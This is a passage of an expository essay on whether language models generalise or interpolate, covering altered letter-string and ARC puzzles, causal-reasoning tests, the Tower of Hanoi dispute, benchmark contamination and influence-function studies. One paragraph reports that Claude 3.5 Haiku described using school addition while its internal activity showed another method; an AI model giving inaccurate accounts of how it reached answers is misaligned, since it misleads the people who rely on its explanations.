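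Lewis and Mitchell then changed the alphabet. Suppose an invented alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z. If "x y l" changes to "x y k", what should "w b f" change to? The last letter moved forward one place, from l to k, so the answer is "w b z". A solver that falls back on the usual alphabet would answer "w b g". Lewis and Mitchell gave such problems to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the invented alphabet printed in full, and also used alphabets made of symbols. People still did well on the simple problems, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was smaller on complex problems, where people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

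Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the invented alphabets had added a separate demand. To find the successor of f, a model has to locate f in an unfamiliar list and then step forward, and LLMs are poor at tracking positions in lists. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. The code could find a letter's place in the list, but the model still had to work out that the puzzle was about successors.

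The reply does not restore the original claim in full. People needed only the printed alphabet, so a model that has to write a program to find the next item in a list of 26 lacks something that they have. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like people can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, 2026) tested children, adults and LLMs on letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, then in a list of symbols. The children and adults easily transferred their skill to the Greek letters and the symbols, but the LLMs did not. Most children know little Greek, so familiarity with the new letters cannot explain their success. On these puzzles, a model with a code tool appears to have the general ability, while the models that this study tested without one mostly do not.

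### Right answers from unintended rules

Both sides in the letter-string dispute counted right answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) also asked solvers to state the rule they had found. They used ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which reasoning models now outscore the average person. In both, a solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 test grids built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

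Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are meant to be arbitrary labels, but a model can exploit their size and order. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. OpenAI's o3 produced this rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule also fitted the examples and gave the right answer, much as "copy three digits and write 0" fitted every example in Marcus's table of binary numbers.

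Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way and those that did not fit them. The table gives results for models that could run Python code. The percentages for intended rules cover all puzzles, including those where the solver produced a wrong grid. For text, they are calculated from the paper's shares for right and wrong grids.

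| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Judged by correct grids alone, o3 scored 46 points higher with text than with images, but the gap shrinks to 17 points when judged by the rules it stated. With text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did, since Claude often stated the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid. With images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the rule. They often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe the right rule and still fail to apply it.

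Giving o3 more computation for reasoning raised its accuracy on text from 68.3 to 77.1 per cent but did not help with images. Letting it use code raised its accuracy on images from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent, because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. So poor vision, more than poor abstraction, seems to have held the models back on images.

People, who saw the puzzles as images, produced the right grid 73 per cent of the time. About 7 per cent of their right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27 per cent for o3 and Gemini and 19 per cent for Claude, which all received the puzzles as text. For nearly a fifth of people's right grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and excluding those grids raises the human figure to 9 per cent. The experimenters collected no rules for people's wrong grids. Nobody has tested whether people would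 also use numerical tricks if they saw the puzzles as rows of digits.

The rule a model states may also not reflect how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding by the method taught in school when its internal activity showed that it had used a different one. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the rules in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, so the rules at least describe what the models produced. Sorting the rules into categories took judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85 per cent of a sample. When the models attempted 48 of the tests three times, their rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases.

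A simple alteration supports the suspicion about digits without relying on stated rules. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". In two runs, its accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. On the harder second edition of ARC, it fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and attribute the fall to training on ARC puzzles in their standard form. The symbols may also be harder for a model to read as a grid, as Dai and Fan's results on counting suggest. Either way, the model kept at least two thirds of its accuracy on the original puzzles when they were presented in a form it had probably never practised.

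### Five uses of one rule

People who have understood a rule can usually do more with it than apply it forwards. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. If the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, a model has to:

- write a program that does this to any suitable grid;
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow the rule;
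- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that somebody has spoiled;
- work back from a finished grid to one that could have produced it.

A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five uses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid in the ordinary test 84 to 89 per cent of the time, but they passed 47, 58 and 38 per cent of the puzzles respectively. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary test, at 63.4 per cent, yet passed about as many puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6.

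Much of the drop is to be expected when a model has to get several tasks right at once. A model that gets each of five independent tasks right 90 per cent of the time will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their scores on the separate tasks, because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in all its forms. They were also inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

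A model may fail at a new use because the use is new or because the model is unreliable at everything. To find out which, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and compared one attempt at each of five different uses with five attempts at a single use. At least one attempt failed 25.5 per cent of the time with different uses and 20.2 per cent of the time with a single use. Almost all of this small difference disappears when the task of inventing a new pair is excluded (15.0 against 14.4 per cent). General unreliability therefore accounts for most of these failures.

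They also report that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. The existence of such cases shows that a model can state a rule exactly and still misapply it, as ChatGPT did with the chess queen. When the program was right and the answer in another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time, but this figure adds little because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program.

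Beger, Yi and Mitchell did not measure how many people would pass all five uses. They ran every model except Claude with little computation for reasoning, so more computation might narrow the gap. The contrast was sharpest on 50 new puzzles that they wrote themselves, where each model passed all five uses between 1 and 8 per cent of the time. These puzzles were harder as well as unfamiliar, and the only human check was that at least one other team member could solve each one.

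### Causes with and without familiar names

Benchmarks of causal reasoning show the same problem more clearly, because a model can often answer a causal question from what people have already written. In 2023 Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported that GPT-4 chose the right direction of cause and effect for 97 per cent of pairs such as altitude and temperature, and correctly answered 92 per cent of a set of "what if" questions. Earlier programs had tried to work out the direction from measurements, whereas GPT-4 needed only the names of the variables. Kıcıman and colleagues also found signs that it had memorised much of the dataset of pairs.

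Zečević, Willig and colleagues objected the same year, in *Causal Parrots*, that LLMs repeat causal facts from their training text without a causal model from which to derive them. To test this, researchers have to remove the familiar names and check how well the LLMs still answer.

The benchmark Corr2Cause, from a 2023 paper by Jin and colleagues, tests causal reasoning with variables called A, B and C. Suppose A and B are unrelated, each is correlated with C, and no other variables are involved. If C caused both A and B, or if the three formed a chain, A and B would normally be correlated too. So A and B must both be causes of C. Jin and colleagues asked 17 language models whether causal claims follow from descriptions like this one, and the models did little better than guessing. Further training on such problems raised scores greatly, but renaming the variables or rephrasing the sentences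 made the trained models fail again. Neither change affected the causes, so the training had taught the models to handle particular wording.

Those models were older and mostly small. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer programs to test stronger ones on two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, interventions (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). For example, a program might add a delivery charge to a price. In the intervention question, the model is told that the charge is 5 and can easily work out the total for a price of 30. In the counterfactual question, the charge is hidden. The model is told only that a price of 20 led to a total of 25, and has to say what the total would have been if the price had been 30. It must first infer the charge from what happened, then change the price and recalculate.

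The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on interventions in code but got fewer than half of the counterfactual questions right. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10 per cent on counterfactual questions about programs with loops, though they could exceed 70 per cent on the matching interventions. The "parrot" objection fits these results poorly, because the programs were newly made and nobody had written down the answers. However, predicting the effect of an intervention on a fully visible program takes little more than tracing its execution. Counterfactual questions also require backward inference, which makes them harder as well as different in kind, and the drop in scores shows that the weakness lies in that step. The results do not show how much of an LLM's knowledge of medicine or economics takes the form of a causal model.

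### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Another way to alter a familiar test is to make it harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

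The models did well on small and medium puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Close to that point, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

A small, constant error rate can explain part of the collapse, because a solution counted only if every move was right. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would finish the ten-disc puzzle without an error in about 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it would almost never do so.

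*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude, raised two further objections. First, listing thousands of moves can exceed a model's output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, they succeeded. Second, the Apple researchers had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke, and it contained errors of its own, but he was right about these puzzles. His point about programs is weaker, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recite.

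*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the two disputed tests. When the river-crossing test included only solvable puzzles, the models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures.

One result in the original paper bears more directly on interpolation than the collapse does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Solution length alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings. However, the two puzzles also differ in other ways, and a river crossing may require more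 search at each step.

### What a fall in accuracy shows, and what robustness would show

If accuracy falls on an altered test, some of the original accuracy depended on the familiar form, provided that the model understood the change and the new version is no harder. Few of these experiments fully meet the second condition. The best way to check it is to give people the same altered items, as the letter-string studies did, finding that people's accuracy hardly fell on the simple problems. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of a fall from 98 to 39 per cent in base 9 reflects a weakness specific to LLMs.

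Altered tests measure both the ability in question and how well a model avoids familiar answers. A model that adds 47 and 35 in base 9 has to avoid giving the answer 82, which its training has made very probable. People have the same difficulty when they first drive on the other side of the road, but their mistakes do not mean that they cannot drive. A model might therefore do worse on an altered version of a famous puzzle than on a new puzzle of equal difficulty, which has no familiar answer to avoid.

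If a model stayed accurate on altered tests, critics could no longer claim that it had merely stored the answers. They could still say that it interpolates among more cases, because a developer who has read about base 9 can generate a million base-9 sums overnight and add them to the training data. Robustness to a published alteration therefore becomes weaker evidence each year. It also may not extend to other alterations, so a model that adds correctly in any base may still fail at chess when the knights and bishops swap places. Stronger evidence would be a model that handles many changes that people chose after its training ended and kept secret.

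## What searches of training data show about benchmark scores

Altered tests show that a model depends on familiar forms, but they don't show how familiar a given benchmark was to it. To measure that, researchers search the training data for the test items, or for texts that would teach a model to solve them. They can do this only where developers publish the data, and the result depends heavily on what they count as a match.

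One task in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, is to write a function for the volume of a sphere. Training could prepare a model for this task in several ways.

| Kind of exposure | Example for the sphere task |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same task, word for word, in a training text |
| Semantic duplicate | A function in another programming language that computes the volume of a sphere |
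| Training on the test task | Thousands of other short Python exercises, none of them about spheres |

The semantic duplicate is a real one. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found it in the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers publish that data. (It has a bug. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns too small a volume.)

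### Filters that match strings

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, nearly always by looking for shared strings of text. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test item and a training text, and GPT-4's searched for shared stretches of 50 characters. Paraphrases and translations pass such filters. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the published accounts for nine models or model families and found only one, for Gemini 2.5, that mentions a check for similar meaning, and that account doesn't explain the method.

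They then ran several of these filters on the semantic duplicates they had found for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

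These figures understate how well the filters work. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, so most of the remaining duplicates were ones that string matching misses.

Even exact duplicates of test items sometimes end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 per cent of the test items of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake. Olmo's reported score on the benchmark rose only from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage, though the model had trained on about half the test. The gain may have been small because reinforcement learning does not show a model the answers to copy.

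### Practising the kind of question

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choosing the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

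They tested 56 base models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is a newer model's advantage in accuracy over an older one pretrained with the same computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models further on the same practice material for each benchmark, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They fitted the equation again after this training.

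| Comparison at equal computing power | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer over older models, after the same practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with some practice over older models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The newer models' advantage disappeared, and practice alone gave older models an advantage of about the same size. Memorised test items probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when testers compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer. When testers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed and a letter to choose, the newer models had a large lead because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

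Critics can use this result to argue that much of the progress of those years, at a given amount of computing power, came from practice for the test. But when the models had equal practice, accuracy still rose closely in line with computing power. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in much smaller ones. The older models were apparently more competent than their performance in an unfamiliar format suggested. The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. All the models had at most 70 billion weights and predated the rise of reasoning models, so the finding may not hold for more recent progress.

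### Searching for duplicates by meaning

String filters miss semantic duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning. They used a network that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

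The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and asked an LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each match was a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs.

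Every MBPP item and 75.9 per cent of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The search found no semantic duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They searched only a sample of the pretraining data, and when they checked the first judge against 190 pairs labelled by hand, it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But the figures could also be too high, because one false match is enough to count an item as duplicated. The first judge accepted no unrelated pairs in the CodeForces sample, but it accepted about 5 per cent of them on MBPP. At that rate, if every item had 100 unrelated matches, more than 99 per cent of items would have at least one false duplicate.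 The second check should have removed many of these. About 40 per cent of the close matches for MBPP were duplicates, far more than such errors would produce, so the finding of widespread duplication is sound even if "100 per cent" is too precise.

A bigger question is whether all these texts should count as contamination. In 63.2 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9 per cent of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems with the same algorithmic solution. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. In 0010001, the best stretch is 001000, with five 0s and one 1, a difference of 4. The search matched this task with an exercise that asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two are equivalent if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a student who had done only the second exercise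 would need some insight to see this and solve the first. Spiesberger and colleagues call a text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For pairs like this one, that definition assumes the ability to recognise a known method in a new problem, which is part of what a programming test should measure.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show how much they raise scores. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark from a similar field.

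For MuSR they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. MuSR's creators had generated each story from a tree of facts, so an LLM could produce semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with changes that don't affect the answer or the reasoning needed to reach it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo 3 was trained on.

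| Benchmark (control) | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
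| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose by more than 21 points. The model had not been trained on these stories or duplicates of them, so it must have become better at this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call the generalisation shallow because the model did not improve on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored close to the 24 per cent expected from guessing on TrueDetective both before and after, so the test was probably too hard for it to show a moderate improvement.

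The equal gains on both halves also raise doubts about whether duplication caused them, since the half with duplicates should then have gained more. Practice on any 125 mysteries from the same generator might have worked as well, and that would be training on the test task. Spiesberger and colleagues did show that similarity of topic is not enough, since training on the texts in Olmo's data closest to MuSR barely changed the score. The worked solutions also mattered, since accuracy rose to about 87 per cent when Claude wrote them but only about 82 per cent when GPT-4.1 mini did.

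The other benchmarks gave different results. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not raise accuracy, and the most altered duplicates lowered it by more than eight points on both halves. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised scores on the unseen half, but they also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, so the gain was not shallow by the study's definition. Like MBPP, HumanEval asks for short Python functions, so the model may simply have become better at writing them.

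### How much duplication is realistic

In these experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. To estimate the effect of a more realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues used their search for MBPP duplicates. They had sampled matches from the closest 0.1 per cent of training texts, and about 40 per cent of those sampled were duplicates. They concluded that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

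They applied this rate to MuSR, making four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries. These 500 duplicates replaced 5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary training examples. They trained three base models on this mixture for ten passes and compared them with the same models trained on clean data. The table gives accuracy on the unseen half after the tenth pass.

| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
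|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models, but the evidence for this effect is weaker for Olmo 3. After five passes, duplicates had made no difference to its accuracy on the unseen half, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent.

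The dose is more doubtful. It comes from MBPP, a benchmark of elementary exercises that any large collection of code will contain many times over, but the experiment applied it to a benchmark with no duplicates in Olmo's data. The estimate may be too high even for MBPP. If 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated each of its 257 test items, duplicates would make up about a tenth of all training examples, unless many examples duplicate several items at once. For a benchmark with few natural duplicates, the effect could be close to zero.

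Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that frontier models' training data contains more duplicates than Olmo's, partly because developers now use LLMs to rewrite training texts. They also grant that shallow gains may be good enough in practice if developers train models on every common task. They think their study shows that benchmark gains are "confounded", and therefore partly shallow, but not "illusory", and they warn against treating it as a debunking.

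### Frequent tasks and the documents behind an answer

A model may also do better on a kind of problem because similar problems are common in its training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that we should understand an LLM through the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word in a particular body of text. On this view, a rare task should be harder than a common one even if the logic is identical. GPT-4, for example, added better in base 8 and base 16 than in the rarer base 9. Such effects would rule out a perfectly general procedure, but not a weak general procedure that improves with practice. *Embers of Autoregression* still concludes that it is remarkable for a system trained on next-word prediction to decode a simple letter cipher at all.

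Counting similar problems doesn't reveal which texts a model relied on for an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changes, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. They approximated the result with an influence function:

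$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{T} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

The first factor describes how the model's answer, measured by $f$, depends on each weight. The last describes how the prediction error on document $x$ depends on each weight, and therefore how training on $x$ changes the weights. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. A document has positive influence if training on it changes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

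Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers that each of two language models gave to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found it 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The collection did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that had little influence.

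The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show a method. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, such as (2, 3) and (5, 9), where the slope is (9 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2. For these questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model always included one that gave the formula or implemented it in code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

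The study's main weakness is its small sample of the pretraining data, 5 million documents or 2.5 billion tokens. Documents with the answers might be highly influential but too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the answers they did find in the sample had little influence. The study also left out the later training on instructions, and it used easy types of reasoning questions that the models could answer reliably. Ruis and colleagues accept that models can retrieve memorised answers when training has repeated them often enough.

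These results make it harder to judge whether the models are interpolating, because it is unclear how closely a training example must resemble the question. A JavaScript function for the slope of a line shares only its method with the question about (2, 3) and (5, 9). If a shared method is enough, a pupil who applies a textbook formula is also interpolating, and the term does not distinguish models from people. If the numbers or wording must be similar, these models were doing something more general than interpolation.

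Spiesberger and colleagues would count the same JavaScript function as a semantic duplicate, and therefore as contamination, if a benchmark asked for a program that computes slopes. Ruis and colleagues would call it procedural knowledge, so the two studies disagree more about terminology than about what models do. A more useful question is how widely a learned method transfers. Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced slope questions did not tend to influence arithmetic or equations, so the methods were general within each type of problem but not across types. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence of wider transfer. Training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved what they later learned from ordinary text, code and mathematics, although the abstract data shared no subject matter with them.

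### Seen problems and faulty tests

A benchmark can mislead because models have seen its problems or because it marks answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix, has both defects. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI audit released in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

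Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them. These effects may partly cancel out, but they can also reinforce each other. If a test requires a particular name that the problem description never mentions, a competent programmer will usually fail it, while a model that has memorised the original fix may pass. Once models solve nearly all the fair problems, further gains on such a benchmark may mostly measure memorisation. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

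### What closed training data hide

Searching for duplicates and tracing documents both required access to the training data, and the developers of most frontier models don't publish theirs. Outsiders therefore can't say how many duplicates those data contain, or how often training repeated them. They know even less about the practice problems used in reinforcement learning, of which Spiesberger and colleagues covered only Olmo's.

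Some researchers try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour alone. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add irrelevant material, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. They compared its accuracy with that of a copy that received one faithful version. Noise should not improve accuracy, so when several models did better on the noisy versions, they inferred that fragments of the question had triggered the models' memory of the benchmark. The gains could also have arisen because the damaged versions together contained the whole question, or because the copies that rewrote it added hints about the answer. The test also used only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 80 per cent would have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

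Developers could search for semantic duplicates themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 new training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, using string matching and a check on meaning. That is about 5 million pairs, a manageable number, but the comparison covered only the new tasks. For larger collections, Spiesberger and colleagues trained small models to recognise duplicates. These models found 84 per cent of the duplicates that the LLM judge had identified for CodeForces and 89 per cent for MBPP. Removing everything the models flag might be a mistake, because it would also remove material that teaches ordinary programming. Developers could instead publish the number of duplicates, which would be enough to let readers judge a score.

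Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the study of training on the test task, believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). As a remedy, he and his co-authors proposed giving every model the same practice before the test. This can be done without seeing the original training data, but it requires permission to train the models further, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable ones. Outsiders can still test those models on problems written after training ended, but they can't work out how much of an existing score came from duplicates in the training data.

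## How models do on problems made to be new

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended, so testers can use such problems even when developers keep their training data secret. But problems can be new to different degrees. One may be a fresh item of a familiar type, such as a school sum with a new story. Another may be a type of task the solver has never practised, and a third may be a problem nobody has solved. Resemblance to training examples should help most with fresh items of a familiar type and least with unsolved problems.

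### Fresh items of a familiar type

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether models scored well on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K because they had memorised its problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests that those models had trained on the originals. The most capable models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

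So memorised items inflated some scores slightly. But GSM1k could not detect the effect of training on similar problems, because a model trained on 600,000 school problems should do as well on new ones as on the originals.

Mathematical contests use harder problems that are new every year. In March 2025, researchers gave several reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, and nearly all the models scored below 5 per cent. That July, according to The Sociable, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is enough for a gold medal and equals five complete solutions out of six. These results show that low scores on new problems soon went out of date, but they don't measure four months of progress because the contests and the models were different.

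In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, with ten problems from their own research. A couple of these had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The Sociable reports that publicly available models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, and two were correct. OpenAI also tried an unreleased model, and staff sometimes asked it to refine an argument. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, and rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

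### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his definition is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

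Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is its practice on the task. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test cases differ from that practice. Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill on the same test, one after 90 units of experience and the other after 990. The first counts as ten times as intelligent because it needed a total of 100 units, while the second needed 1,000.

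Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. Chollet therefore designed the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to hold priors and experience down. They require only basic ideas about objects, numbers, shapes and goals, and each has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. In one puzzle, described by Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, every group of fewer than three connected tiles of one colour turns green. Here is a small invented example of that rule, with R for red, G for green and dots for black:

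```
Input            Output
R R . . R        R R . . G
R . . . .        R . . . .
. . R R .        . . G G .
```

The rule "turn everything green except the largest group" also fits this example. A second example with two large groups would rule it out, which is one reason each puzzle comes with several examples.

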